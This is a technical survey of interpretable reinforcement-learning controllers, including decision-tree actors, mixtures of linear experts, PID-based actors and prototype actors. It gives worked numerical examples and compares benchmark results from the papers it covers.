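Some runs settled on clearly worse policies, so training was less reliable than it appears from the averages. Gokhale and colleagues suspect that the tests near the top of the tree are the cause, because a change of input there affects the output of every leaf below. Some trees also learned redundant tests. For example, if a tree first tests whether the price is below 10 cents and, when it is, tests whether the price is below 15 cents, the second test is always true and one of the four leaves is unreachable. Deleting such a test doesn't change the controller, but in some runs redundant or conflicting tests led to worse results. The depth-3 trees had unused leaves too. Gokhale and colleagues suggest penalizing redundancy in the training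 objective.

A later home energy paper, *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025), lets some branches grow deeper than others, so that a tree can have more tests where they help most.

Training the tree directly is still unusual in this field. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) identifies only two notable studies that learn tree controllers for energy, one for a microgrid and one for ventilation, and in both the tree copies another controller. The paper argues that a small tree may be unable to copy such a controller accurately, but might perform well by behaving differently. The home battery study, which is not one of the two, offers some support for this.

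### A tree that stays hard during training

Silva's and Gokhale's trees are soft during training and become hard only afterwards. Paleja and colleagues designed Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) to make hard decisions from the first training step. An ICCT turns a state into an action in four steps.

Each branching point has a weight for every state value, but its test uses only one state value. A softmax function turns the sizes of the weights into shares that add up to 1, and the tree keeps the input with the largest share. Paleja and colleagues give an example with state values x = [2, 3], weights w = [2, 1] and a threshold of b = 1. The shares are about 0.73 and 0.27, so the test uses only the first input and becomes 2x₁ − 1.

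With x₁ = 2, the test gives 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, and the sigmoid of 3 is 0.95. The tree rounds this to 1 and takes the true branch. The test is equivalent to "x₁ is greater than 0.5" and does not use the second state value.

**Follow the branches to a leaf.** The remaining tests work in the same way, and exactly one leaf is active at the end.

Each leaf computes each action with a separate linear formula, such as one for the main engine and one for the side boosters. Each formula uses only the e state values with the largest selection weights, where e is a number the designer sets in advance. If e = 0, the leaf outputs constants, and if e equals the number of state values, each formula uses all of them.

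In the backward pass, the straight-through estimator uses the shares 0.73 and 0.27 instead of 1 and 0. Training therefore keeps updating the second weight even while the tree does not use the second input. If the second weight becomes larger than the first, the test switches to the second input.

The branching point in the example is the one from the previous section that, after hardening, sent the state (0.2, 3) down the wrong branch. An ICCT sends that state down the same branch, but does so during training. If the resulting action is bad, the critic learns its low value, and training can adjust the threshold and the leaf formulas.

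The linear formulas matter because constants represent smooth control inefficiently. Suppose the right action is a = x, for x between −1 and 1, and an error of up to 0.1 is acceptable. A tree with constant leaves needs ten leaves, each covering an interval of width 0.2. If the right action is x₁ + x₂, with both values between −1 and 1, it needs at least 400. A single linear leaf represents either rule exactly. Paleja and colleagues prove that a large enough tree can approximate any continuous function, even with constant leaves, but such a tree may be far too large to read.

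Paleja and colleagues trained their trees with SAC, not DDPG. The critic was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, and training lasted 500,000 steps on five of their six tasks. None of the four steps in the design requires SAC, and Paleja and colleagues argue that it works with any reinforcement-learning update rule.

### Reading one path of the lander tree

Paleja and colleagues print a complete tree for Lunar Lander, with eight leaves and one state value in each formula. Its leftmost path applies when the left leg is off the ground, the lander's horizontal velocity exceeds −0.07 and its angular velocity is positive. The two commands are then

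main engine = 2.1 × (tilt angle) + 0.2,

side boosters = 9.8 × (tilt angle) − 0.5.

At a tilt of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, the main command is 0.21 + 0.2 = 0.41, which runs the main engine at about 70% power. The side command is 0.98 − 0.5 = 0.48, so the side boosters stay off, because the Farama Foundation's documentation says they fire only for commands outside the range −0.5 to 0.5. If the tilt is below about −5.5 degrees, the main command is negative and the main engine shuts off.

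A reader can also see that none of the path's tests or formulas uses the height or the vertical velocity, so on this path a lander that is falling fast gets the same thrust as one that is hovering. It may still land safely, since a change in any of the three tested values moves it to another leaf with different formulas, but an engineer who has read the path knows to test a fast descent in the simulator.

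Paleja and colleagues give the velocity threshold as −0.07 metres per second, but in the simulator's scaling it corresponds to −0.35 distance units per second.

The printed tree is also a weaker controller than less sparse versions. Trees with one state value per formula averaged 190.1 points over five runs, just short of the 200 needed to count as solved, while trees with two values per formula averaged 258.4.

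### What hardening after training does to the score

To measure the benefit of keeping a tree hard during training, Paleja and colleagues adapted the tree of Silva and colleagues to continuous actions, trained it with SAC and hardened it afterwards. They tested constant leaves and linear leaves that use every state value. In Lane Keeping, one of their driving tasks, the controller steers a car along a curving lane.

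| Task | Leaves | Soft tree | Same tree, hardened | ICCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | constant | 1,000 | 5 | 984 |
| Inverted Pendulum | linear | 1,000 | 84 | 1,000 |
| Lunar Lander | constant | 226.4 | −451.6 | 192.4 |
| Lunar Lander | linear | 289.0 | −126.6 | 300.5 |
| Lane Keeping | constant | 464.7 | −43,526 | 374.2 |
| Lane Keeping | linear | 469.7 | −39,826 | 476.6 |

With linear leaves, the comparison between the soft tree and the ICCT is fair because both have the same number of leaves on each task. The ICCT scores slightly higher on the lander and lane tasks, even though each of its tests uses only one input. With constant leaves, ICCTs need 32 leaves on each of the first two tasks, where the soft trees need two and eight, and still score a little lower. This fits the earlier point about constants, because a soft tree, unlike a hard one, can blend a few constants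 into a smooth response.

The pendulum result shows both mismatches described in the previous section. The soft tree has two constant leaves and a single test that combines all four state values. After hardening, the tree tests only one state value and chooses between two pushes, and the pole fell after five steps on average.

The losses were milder in traffic. On a simulated multi-lane ring road, where the controller tries to smooth the flow of 21 other cars, hardening cut the constant-leaf tree's score from 1,248 to 665. The size of the drop in Lane Keeping is very uncertain, with standard errors of 15,905 and 21,230 for the two hardened trees. Still, hardening lowered the average score on each of the six tasks, with either kind of leaf.

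A second experiment tested whether random noise helps an ICCT choose its inputs and branches. The Gumbel-softmax method adds random numbers to the weights before each choice, drawn so that the tree picks each option with its softmax probability. In the example with weights 2 and 1, the test would use the lower-weighted input 27% of the time. On a path with three such tests, at least one would use the lower-weighted input on 61% of passes.

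This much randomness was harmful. Trees with full linear leaves were more robust than the trees with two state values per formula, whose lander scores appear in the previous section. Their lander score fell from 300.5 to 276.7 with the noise and to 239.0 after hardening. Their formulas use every state value, so the noise could disturb only the tests. With one value per formula, the lander score fell from 190.1 to 113.2 with the noise and to −20.1 after hardening. In Lane Keeping, the score for the same kind of tree fell from 437.6 to −853.4, and hardening raised it only to −658.1. Noise is often used to keep a learner from settling too early, but here it made the controller unpredictable while the leaves were being trained. SAC already explores by randomising the action, so the extra noise may have added little.

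### Refitting the tree instead of differentiating it

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) introduces decision tree policy optimization (DTPO), which trains a hard tree with constant leaves directly, without needing a gradient through the tree. Vos and Verwer argue that soft trees often lose much of their performance when hardened, and that the linear formulas in an ICCT's leaves make it harder to interpret.

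Vos and Verwer designed DTPO for discrete actions. It builds on PPO, the on-policy method that Silva and colleagues also used. In each round, the current tree chooses the actions for 10,000 steps. A neural network estimates how good each state is, and the algorithm uses these estimates to calculate whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. It then calculates slightly improved action probabilities for every visited state. For example, suppose the tree gave left and right a probability of 0.5 each, and going left turned out one unit better than expected. With Vos and Verwer's step size of 1, the improved probabilities are about 0.73 for left and 0.27 for right.

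The algorithm then fits a new tree to these improved probabilities with a standard regression-tree method that picks one split at a time to reduce squared error. The new tree replaces the old one only if it improves the training objective. Every ten rounds, DTPO tests a version of the tree that always takes the most probable action in each leaf, and the best of these versions becomes the final controller.

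Each round starts from an empty tree, so no early mistake in the structure is permanent. But the new tree is trained only on the latest batch, so with a small batch it would lose what earlier trees had learned. Silva and colleagues had warned that relearning a tree from scratch is inefficient and may not converge.

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER, which trains a neural network to estimate action values and then fits a tree to its choices. They used 17 tasks with discrete actions and limited trees to 16 leaves. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task with two actions, DTPO averaged 493.75 out of a possible 500, VIPER averaged 367.10 and a PPO network averaged 492.62. In Pendulum, the controller swings a hanging arm upright, and scores closer to 0 are better. Vos and Verwer replaced its continuous torque with a choice between full force to the left or right. DTPO scored −628, compared with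 −207 for VIPER and −149 for PPO. Neither method of building trees was better overall, and VIPER did well on the same tasks as the neural network it imitated.

The trees are readable when the task is easy. Four leaves are enough to play CartPole almost perfectly, but a version in which the pole starts out hanging down needs 64 or more. One tree for this harder version has 29 leaves, and Vos and Verwer admit that it may be too large to understand completely, though its outer structure is clear. The tree usually sends the cart back toward the middle when it is left of −0.897 or right of 0.912. Training did not force these thresholds to be nearly symmetric, so their symmetry suggests that the tree learned something real about the task.

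Kaptein's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Action Environments* (2025), extended DTPO to continuous actions. Each leaf holds the mean and spread of a normal distribution over torques. The tree samples from this distribution during training and uses the mean afterwards. With up to 32 leaves, it reached a return of about −200 on Pendulum, averaged over three runs, which roughly matched RPO, a variant of PPO with a neural actor. The tree needed about 12.5 million steps, compared with about 350,000 for the network. The gap in computing time was smaller, and the tree was ahead for the first 400 seconds.

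Kaptein also tested the simpler approach of dividing the torque range into evenly spaced settings and running the original DTPO with 16 leaves. Three settings worked better than two, but every finer division scored worse than both:

| Number of torque settings | Mean return over six runs |
|---|---|
| 2 | −684 |
| 3 | −500 |
| 5 | −780 |
| 9 | −813 |
| 64 | −1,029 |

Every division includes the two extreme torques, so any tree possible with two settings is also possible with 64. The tree that scored −684 was therefore available in the finer version, but training did not produce it or anything as good. Kaptein suggests that 16 leaves may be too few to represent a good policy with so many settings, but this cannot fully explain the result. Kaptein's other suggestions fit the results better: neighbouring torques have such similar effects that the algorithm struggles to tell which is better,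 and more settings require more data.

These results support giving each leaf a real number when the action is continuous. They also raise the possibility that having only five settings made the home battery's tree easier to train as well as easier to explain.

In principle, DTPO's refitting step could also work with DDPG. It needs only a direction in which to change the action in each state, and DDPG's critic provides one. In the earlier worked example, the action was 0.3 and the critic's slope was 1.4, so a step size of 0.1 would give a target action of 0.44. A regression tree could fit these targets for many states at once. Vos and Verwer did not try this. DDPG's usual batch of 64 transitions would be too small, but its replay buffer could supply a much larger one.

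A decision tree can also learn to copy a trained network. *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees* reports that small trees copying TD3 networks came close to benchmark scores.

### Letting training decide the size of the tree

An ICCT's designer has to fix the number of leaves in advance. A tree with too few leaves cannot represent a good policy, and one with too many is needlessly hard to read. Paleja and colleagues sketch a way to grow the tree during use. A copy one level deeper learns alongside the original, and the original gains the copy's extra branches wherever they lead to more definite actions.

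Hellouin de Menibus works in the opposite direction and lets training remove branches. The method, SPLIT-PO, adds an on-off switch to every branching point of an ICCT. When a switch is off, the tree skips the test and always takes the right-hand branch, so everything on the left becomes unreachable. Switching off the first test of an eight-leaf tree removes four leaves at once. The switches learn through the straight-through estimator, and the training loss includes a penalty for each one that is on:

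λ Σ σ(gᵢ),

where gᵢ is the learned setting of switch i and λ is the strength of the penalty. The published settings for λ range from 0.000001 to 0.01, so a designer no longer has to choose the number of leaves but does have to tune λ.

Hellouin de Menibus does not state which results came from DDPG and which from SAC. On Inverted Pendulum, trees with two leaves scored a perfect 1,000 when their formulas used two or more state values, and 958 when they used only one. The lander results are more informative. The comparison trees are Hellouin de Menibus's own version of the ICCT, with eight leaves:

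| State values per formula | SPLIT-PO score | SPLIT-PO leaves | ICCT score, 8 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130.4 | 3 | 107.4 |
| 2 | 245.0 | 1 | 77.6 |
| 3 | 248.4 | 3 | 257.2 |
| all 8 | 285.2 | 1 | 279.0 |

SPLIT-PO appears to match or beat the ICCT with far fewer leaves, but the comparison is unreliable because Hellouin de Menibus could not get the original ICCT code to run and had to rewrite it. The rewritten version scored 77.6 with two state values per formula, whereas Paleja and colleagues reported 258.4 for theirs. Some of SPLIT-PO's advantage may therefore come from poor tuning of the rewritten ICCT. The scores also varied widely, by 71 points either way for the SPLIT-PO tree with two values per formula. For comparison, a neural network scored 287.4.

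SPLIT-PO learned more slowly than the network. It needed more than 1,000 episodes on the lander, compared with about 750 for the network, and training was sometimes unstable. Hellouin de Menibus had ten weeks for the project and acknowledges having little time for tuning.

Surprisingly, the best lander tree has only one leaf, so it has no tests left and is not really a tree. It is a pair of linear formulas, one for each engine command, followed by a function that keeps the commands between −1 and 1. Hellouin de Menibus counts 221 parameters for it, but that figure includes switched-off tests and unreachable leaves. The formulas contain only 16 weights and two offsets. The one-leaf controller with two state values per formula has just four weights and two offsets, and it averages 245 points, above the 200 needed to solve the task.

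Lunar Lander is therefore a weak test of whether a tree's branches are useful, because a high score may come more from the linear formulas in the leaves than from the conditions that choose between them.

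## Actors built from linear controllers or named behaviours

The lander can be controlled with one linear formula per engine, but harder tasks usually need different formulas in different situations, and something has to choose between them. Many readable actors share the form

a = Σₖ gₖ(s) · aₖ(s),

where each aₖ is a sub-controller that proposes an action and gₖ is the weight that the gate gives to its proposal. The weights usually lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. An ICCT has this form, with a tree as the gate and linear leaves as the sub-controllers, and other designs set the weights by similarity to stored examples.

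An actor that outputs a weighted sum of sub-controllers can still be hard to read. *SAC-MoE* (2025) has this form, but its router and experts work on abstract tokens instead of named state values, so a reader could understand little of either. In other designs, a person can read the sub-controllers but not the gate.

### One action through two experts

Suppose the lander is at a height of 0.5 with a vertical velocity of −0.4, and two experts each compute a main-engine command. The braking expert is the rule from the first section, −2 × (vertical velocity) − 0.4, which gives 0.4, or 70% power. The coasting expert is −0.5 × (vertical velocity) − 0.6, which gives −0.4 and leaves the engine off.

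The gate scores the braking expert at −3 × (vertical velocity) = 1.2 and the coasting expert at 2 × (height) = 1.0. A softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. A soft gate blends the proposals into 0.55 × 0.4 + 0.45 × (−0.4) = 0.04, which runs the engine at 52% power. A hard gate uses only the higher-scoring expert, so the command is 0.4.

With the hard gate, a reader needs only one formula to explain the command. The gate is also readable, because the lander brakes when its falling speed exceeds two thirds of its height, in the simulator's units. At this speed, the engine would shut off above a height of 0.6. If a large neural network had produced the same weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the rest of the arithmetic would be the same, but the reader could not work out that height from the formulas.

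### SMOSE: linear experts and a linear router

In *SMOSE* (Sparse Mixture of Shallow Experts), Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2025) built an actor from eight linear experts and a linear router. Each expert has one formula per joint, and the router uses another formula to score each expert. Only the expert with the highest score acts.

SAC trains the actor alongside an ordinary neural critic. The router applies a softmax before it picks the winning expert, so an update can adjust the weights behind all eight scores, including those of experts that did not act. This requires the backward pass to use the softmax's gradient in place of the hard choice's, much as in the straight-through estimator, although the published formula simply sets the winner's weight to 1.

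A mixture can collapse during training. An expert that starts slightly ahead gets chosen more often, improves faster and ends up doing everything. To prevent this, the training loss includes two penalties for uneven use of the experts. One of them is

½ · (standard deviation / mean)²,

computed over the total preference that each expert receives in a batch. It is 0 when the eight experts share the work equally and 3.5 when one expert gets all of it.

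Vincze and colleagues ran ten training runs of a million steps on each of six MuJoCo tasks, then tested every controller on 100 episodes. In Reacher, a two-joint arm moves its fingertip to a target, and scores closer to 0 are better. In Swimmer, a three-part chain propels itself through a fluid. The readable baselines are programs found by evolutionary search (the table gives the better of two methods) and Metric-40, a mixture of 40 linear experts. The small network has roughly as many parameters as SMOSE uses for one decision, and the medium network has roughly as many as SMOSE uses in total.

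| Task | Evolved programs | Metric-40 | SMOSE | Small SAC network | Medium SAC network | Large SAC network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 1,090 | 775 | 4,224 | 2,967 | 4,021 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 1,150 | 2,005 | 2,816 | 3,076 | 3,224 | 2,636 |
| Ant | 1,210 | 2,211 | 3,245 | 4,163 | 4,894 | 5,255 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,389 | 2,211 | 7,310 | 7,214 | 8,992 | 11,810 |
| Reacher | −58.5 | not tested | −5.5 | −4.8 | −4.0 | −3.8 |
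| Swimmer | 280 | not tested | 45 | 59 | 72 | 69 |

SMOSE beats the readable baselines on five tasks, but the comparison is rough because Vincze and colleagues read the baselines' scores off plots in earlier papers. Metric-40 also has the same score and error on Ant and HalfCheetah, so one of the two results is probably a copying mistake. The comparison with SAC networks is more reliable because the same researchers trained both with the same settings. SMOSE nearly matches the large SAC network on Walker2d but reaches only 62% of its return on HalfCheetah. On Ant, three of the ten runs ended with low returns, which lowered the average.

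Readability probably explains little of the Swimmer result. All the SAC networks also score far below the evolved programs, which suggests that SAC trains poorly on this task with any actor.

The longer preprint, *SMOSE* (2024), reports how return changes with the number of experts:

| Experts | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,921 | 2,358 | 3,217 | 6,350 |
| 5 | 4,209 | 2,521 | 3,177 | 7,074 |
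| 8 | 4,224 | 2,816 | 3,245 | 7,310 |
| 16 | 4,460 | 3,213 | 3,243 | 7,925 |
| 32 | 4,178 | 3,329 | 3,523 | 7,970 |

On Walker2d, an actor with three experts achieves 93% of the return of one with eight. Going from eight experts to 32 raises the return by 18% on Hopper and 9% on HalfCheetah, but the reader then has four times as many formulas to understand. Vincze and colleagues chose eight as a compromise.

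### What a reader learns from SMOSE's formulas

Eight experts are still a lot to read when the body has many joints. On Walker2d, with 17 state values and six joints, the published count is 1,872 parameters. That count appears to include the formulas for SAC's training noise. Without them, 1,008 numbers remain, 144 in the router and 108 in each expert. One expert sets the torque on the right leg to approximately

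4.7 × (torso angle) − 14.6 × (right thigh) − 13.0 × (right leg) + 10.5 × (left thigh) + 10.1 × (left leg),

and there are 47 more formulas like it, not counting the router. The printed formulas also leave out small weights, which the deployed controller still uses.

Reacher's controller is easier to interpret because it depends almost entirely on four values: the target's two coordinates and the horizontal and vertical gaps between fingertip and target. Vincze and colleagues describe each expert, concluding that one tends to move away from the target and that another probably builds momentum for later experts to use. The formulas don't confirm these guesses about purpose. A positive torque at the shoulder moves the fingertip up when the arm points right and down when it points left, so readers can't tell from the sign of a single weight whether the arm is approaching the target.

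The written interpretation also contains mistakes. For one expert, the printed formula gives the horizontal gap a weight of +3.0 in the second joint's torque, but the diagram of the learned weights shows −3.0. The text then explains why the two joints respond to this gap in opposite ways, although according to the diagram they respond in the same way. Readers can catch such an error by checking the weights, but it also shows that even the designers of a linear controller can easily misread the controller.

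To make the router easier to read, Vincze and colleagues label the states in the replay buffer with the expert the router chose, then fit one decision tree per expert. Each tree predicts whether its expert should act in a given state, and the trees printed as examples are at most three levels deep. The trees are surrogates, since the linear router still selects the expert, and the description of the method gives no figure for their fidelity. Because each tree is fit separately, two trees might both select their experts in the same state, or none of the eight might. The linear scores are harder to read than the trees, but they always identify the expert that acts.

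### HyperCombinator: few linear policies, chosen by a network

Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, counted how many linear formulas an ordinary network uses as its active units change. In a 1,000-step run with a simulated cheetah, a SAC-trained network used about 950 different formulas.

The HyperCombinator fixes the number of linear sub-policies in advance. A neural network reads the state and picks one sub-policy from a list of, say, eight. The actor multiplies the state by that sub-policy's weights, adds an offset that all the sub-policies share, and squashes the result into the allowed range. The network also picks a single sub-policy during training, and a straight-through estimator supplies the gradient. Gumbel noise, which badly damaged Paleja's trees, is added only when SAC updates the actor, not when the agent acts in the environment. A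 bonus for using all the sub-policies discourages the network from relying on only a few.

Wabartha and Pineau trained the design with SAC on 23 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten runs per task. They report the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Actor | Score | Tasks on which it was at most 3% worse than SAC |
|---|---|---|
| 8 sub-policies | 0.81 | 57% |
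| 64 sub-policies | 0.85 | 78% |
| Ordinary SAC network | 0.87 | |

On a walking task they varied the number of sub-policies from 4 to 256. Four already averaged more than 900 points, and the return tended to rise up to 128, where it came close to SAC's. With 256 it fell, perhaps because so many sub-policies are hard to coordinate.

Mazes, in which a four-legged robot had to find its way to a goal, were harder. Wabartha and Pineau combined their actor with an algorithm designed for such tasks. With 64 sub-policies, the actor did well in all the mazes. With 8, it solved a U-shaped maze most of the time but was less reliable in the others. Every version needed more training than the neural actor.

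When Wabartha and Pineau replaced 100 consecutive actions of the cheetah with random ones, their actors lost no more reward overall than SAC did, even though switching between formulas makes the action jump, which could make the controller fragile.

### The opaque gate

A reader can list every formula that a HyperCombinator might use but cannot tell why it uses a particular one at a given moment. Wabartha and Pineau include an understandable choice of sub-policy among six properties that an interpretable actor of this kind should have, and they acknowledge that their design lacks it. They describe the design as interpretable only once the choice of sub-policy is given.

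This gap can mislead a reader about which inputs matter. If the lander's active formula gives the tilt a weight of zero, the tilt may still have affected the action by determining which formula the network selected. At another angle, the network might have selected one that gives full power.

The gate is also far larger than the sub-policies. For a cheetah with 17 state values and six actions, eight sub-policies have 816 weights and six shared offsets, while the gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 2.1 million parameters. In the extreme case, replacing the sub-policies with 64 fixed actions would make the network an ordinary opaque policy with 64 options. The number of sub-policies therefore measures how varied the actor's responses can be, but is a poor guide to how hard its behaviour is to predict. SMOSE's router, with 144 numbers on Walker2d, is much easier to inspect,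 but the two designs were tested on different task suites, so their results don't show how much using a linear router lowers return.

Watching which sub-policies the gate chooses does help show what they do. For the cheetah, the gate's choices repeat in a cycle that matches its stride. In one maze run, the robot alternated between two sub-policies to walk straight and between two others to turn, which Wabartha and Pineau confirmed by comparing the sequence with a video. Labels such as "turning" describe only the runs that someone watched, so the sub-policies given that label may still be active on a straight path in a new maze.

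*REALM* (2026) suggests another remedy, although it is a method for prediction, not control. It assigns data points to local linear models, then fits a separate linear classifier to those assignments, so that the classifier's weights explain why each point was assigned to its model. The classifier is a surrogate for the original assignments, but in a variant it makes the assignments itself. An engineer could do the same with a HyperCombinator by fitting a linear gate to the network's choices and deploying that gate. A poor fit could do more harm in control than in prediction, because one wrong choice also changes the states that follow.

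### Named forces in a DDPG actor

The designs so far come from SAC. Lehis, Siam and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Head DDPG for Pursuit-Evasion with Interpretable Behavioral Decomposition*, used DDPG itself and gave the sub-controllers names. Ten pursuers chase two evaders on a 20-by-20 grid, and each pursuer sees only what is nearby. Its movement is

F = α · F_pursuit + β · F_cohesion + γ · F_separation,

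with three weights that add up to 1. The pursuit force points to the nearest visible evader and has length 1. The cohesion force averages the directions to teammates at a medium distance. The separation force pushes away from agents close by, and more strongly the closer they are.

In the paper's equations and algorithm, the forces are fixed geometric formulas and the network sets only the weights α, β and γ, so the sub-controllers are fully readable. The actor then rounds F to one of four grid directions or stays put. The paper's overview, however, describes the network as outputting the forces as well as the weights.

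Suppose an evader is far to the right, a group of teammates is above, and two other teammates stand one and two cells to the right. The pursuit force is (1, 0), the cohesion force is (0, 1) and the separation force is (−1.5, 0). With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the total is

(0.5 − 0.45, 0.2) = (0.05, 0.2),

so the pursuer moves up. Pursuit has the largest weight but hardly affects the direction, because separation nearly cancels it. A reader who looked only at the weights would call this agent a chaser. The weighted forces explain the move correctly, and they also show that the agent would have moved right if the two teammates had not been in its way.

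The forces limit what the network can do, because the total must lie inside the triangle formed by the three force vectors whatever the weights are. If only the pursuit force is active, the pursuer heads for the evader. But when forces conflict, as they do here, the outcome depends on the weights the network assigns. Inspecting its two hidden layers of 128 units doesn't explain why it gave separation a weight of 0.3. If that weight had been 0.1, with the difference added to pursuit, the agent would have moved right.

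The behaviours' names also need checking against their formulas. The text describes separation as keeping pursuers away from each other, but the formula includes evaders among the agents to avoid. The separation term would therefore push a pursuer away from its target just as it was about to make a capture.

Lehis and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested it on 1,000 episodes per run:

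| Method | Episodes with all evaders caught | Steps to last capture |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Head DDPG | 85.2% | 28.9 |
| Standard DDPG | 72.6% | 39.7 |
| PPO | 67.4% | 44.2 |
| DQN | 61.2% | 48.5 |

Multi-Head DDPG still outperformed standard DDPG in conditions the agents had not trained for. It succeeded in 81.7% of episodes with 15 agents, against 67.1% for standard DDPG. With faster evaders the figures were 75.3% and 60.4%, and with moving obstacles 69.8% and 57.3%.

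These results show that the named forces did not hurt performance, but they don't show that learning to weight them helped. The multi-head actor starts with a formula that points at the nearest evader, while standard DDPG has to learn that direction from positions. The comparison doesn't include a version with three equal, fixed weights, which would have shown how much the network adds. The task was also easier than the paper's formal definition suggests. The definition allows captures to require several pursuers around an evader, but in the experiments one adjacent pursuer was enough.

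Rounding creates another problem for DDPG. The critic learns from the unrounded movement, but the environment responds only to the rounded one, so small changes in direction usually have no effect. Lehis and colleagues argue that two slightly different directions still produce different gradients and that this preserves useful detail. But the true value is the same for all movements that round to the same direction, so any slope the critic learns there comes from how it smooths between them.

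The evidence that agents specialise is unreliable. Lehis and colleagues describe one agent as a pursuit specialist, with an average α of about 0.94, and several others as generalists, with all three weights between 0.95 and 0.98. The weights in the equation add up to 1, so they can't all be near 1, and the reported numbers must be something else. Without knowing what they are, we can't use them to tell which force guided an agent.

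### Actors built around a PID controller

Most industrial machines already run on a readable controller. A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller computes its action from the error e, the difference between the target and the measured value:

a = K_p · e + K_i · (accumulated error) + K_d · (rate of change of the error).

The three constants are called gains. With K_p = 0.2, K_i = 0.05 and K_d = 0, an error of 2 and an accumulated error of 5 give an action of 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. The first term responds to the present error, and the second keeps changing the action as long as an error persists.

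*Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) uses the PID formula as the actor in DDPG. The gains are the actor's parameters, and a deep critic provides the gradient for adjusting them. A fourth parameter handles windup, in which the accumulated error keeps growing while a valve or motor is already at its limit. Training can start from gains that an engineer already uses, and it produces an ordinary PID controller with no neural network.

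On a simulated process with a delay, Lawrence and colleagues updated the controller's gains after every step, every ten steps or every episode. All three schedules ended with about the same gains and similar rewards. Because the controller had only two gains, they could plot each pair against the known boundary between stable and unstable control, which would be impossible for a network with 100,000 weights. The plot showed that updating at every step had taken the gains across the boundary early in training, which explained a dip in reward.

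Other designs keep the PID formula but let a network change the gains at every step. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) trains its network with an evolutionary method, and *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) uses PPO. *Differentiable Reinforcement Learning for Path Tracking by an Agile Fish-Like Robot* (2026) trains a network with three hidden layers to set six gains within fixed limits, such as 0 to 1 for the steering gains.

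At any moment a reader can see the current gains and use them to reproduce the action. The limits on the gains also rule out some behaviour, such as a proportional steering term with the opposite sign to the error. But the gains can be misleading if they depend on the error. Suppose the network sets K_p to 1 when the error is 0.2 and to 0.2 when the error is 1. The proportional term is 0.2 both times, so it doesn't grow with the error as the formula suggests, and a reader can't see this from the gains at a single step. Lawrence and colleagues avoid changing the gains at every step partly because it makes stability harder to analyse, even if each set of gains would be stable on its own.

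A network can also add a correction to the PID controller's action. If the PID part contributes 2e and the network contributes −1.5e, the machine behaves as if the gain were 0.5, so the listed gain of 2 is misleading. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc, 2026) prevents this, in a simplified setting that counts only the cost of the next step, by building the correction from features that are uncorrelated with the three PID terms. The best gains are then the same with or without the correction, and the correction can add only what no PID controller could. In the paper's nonlinear example, even a perfect correction lowers the cost by only 5.88%.

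The benefit was also small when Félix-Arredondo and colleagues trained the correction and the gains together over longer runs. When they started from a carefully tuned PID controller, joint training lowered the cost by 3.5%, 3.5% and 1.9% on three families of simulated machines. In the third family, most of the improvement seems to have come from further tuning of the PID part. When they started from generic gains, the method missed its 5% improvement target in every family. They did not use DDPG, but the results suggest that an engineer should check how much a neural correction adds before accepting a part of the controller that nobody can read.

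Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used no neural network in the final controller. They used the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation in which a controller must bring an output to a target while limiting energy use and wear. The simulation's three inputs are velocity, gain (a machine setting, not a PID gain) and shift. A PID controller can adjust velocity to reach the target but has no rule for the other two inputs.

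Gu and colleagues trained DDPG, TD3 and SAC 50 times each, with their own reward function. DDPG and TD3 runs either succeeded or failed outright, and one failed TD3 run drove the output to 100 when the target was 70. The best TD3 agent held gain at −1 and shift at +1. Gu and colleagues fixed these two values, retuned the proportional and integral terms by trying 100 combinations, and ran that controller alone.

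| Controller | Total reward |
|---|---|
| PID, gain and shift at 0 | −291.56 |
| Best TD3 agent | −204.92 |
| PID with TD3's two settings | −203.46 |

The paper calls the resulting controller a hybrid of PID and reinforcement learning, but the controller contains no neural correction, so a reader can follow every calculation from error to action. Only the reason why −1 and +1 are good settings is missing, because it was encoded in the discarded network. Both values are at the ends of their allowed ranges, so trying the lowest, middle and highest value of each setting would have found them without TD3. This takes nine combinations, or 900 when combined with the existing search over PID gains.

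## Actors that compare the state with stored examples

A prototype actor stores a small number of example states, called prototypes, and attaches an action to each. It measures how close the current state is to every prototype and blends their actions, giving the closest prototypes the most weight. This is another weighted sum of sub-controllers, with similarity as the gate. In the simplest designs, each sub-controller is a single fixed action. This design is appealing because people also often explain decisions by pointing to an earlier case.

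### From distances to an action

A common measure of similarity is

φₖ = exp(−τ‖s − sₖ‖²),

where s is the current state, sₖ is prototype k, ‖s − sₖ‖ is the straight-line distance between them and τ sets how quickly similarity fades. The similarity is 1 at the prototype itself and close to 0 far away.

Suppose τ = 1 and the lander's state is 0.47 from one prototype and 1.27 from another. The similarities are about 0.8 and 0.2. Normally the actor would divide them by their total to get weights, but here they already add up to 1. If the stored main-engine commands are 0.5 and −0.5, the actor outputs

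0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.3,

which runs the engine at 65% power.

DDPG could train the stored actions directly, because the derivative of the output with respect to each stored action is that action's weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a critic slope of 1.4, the gradients would be 1.12 for the first stored action and 0.28 for the second.

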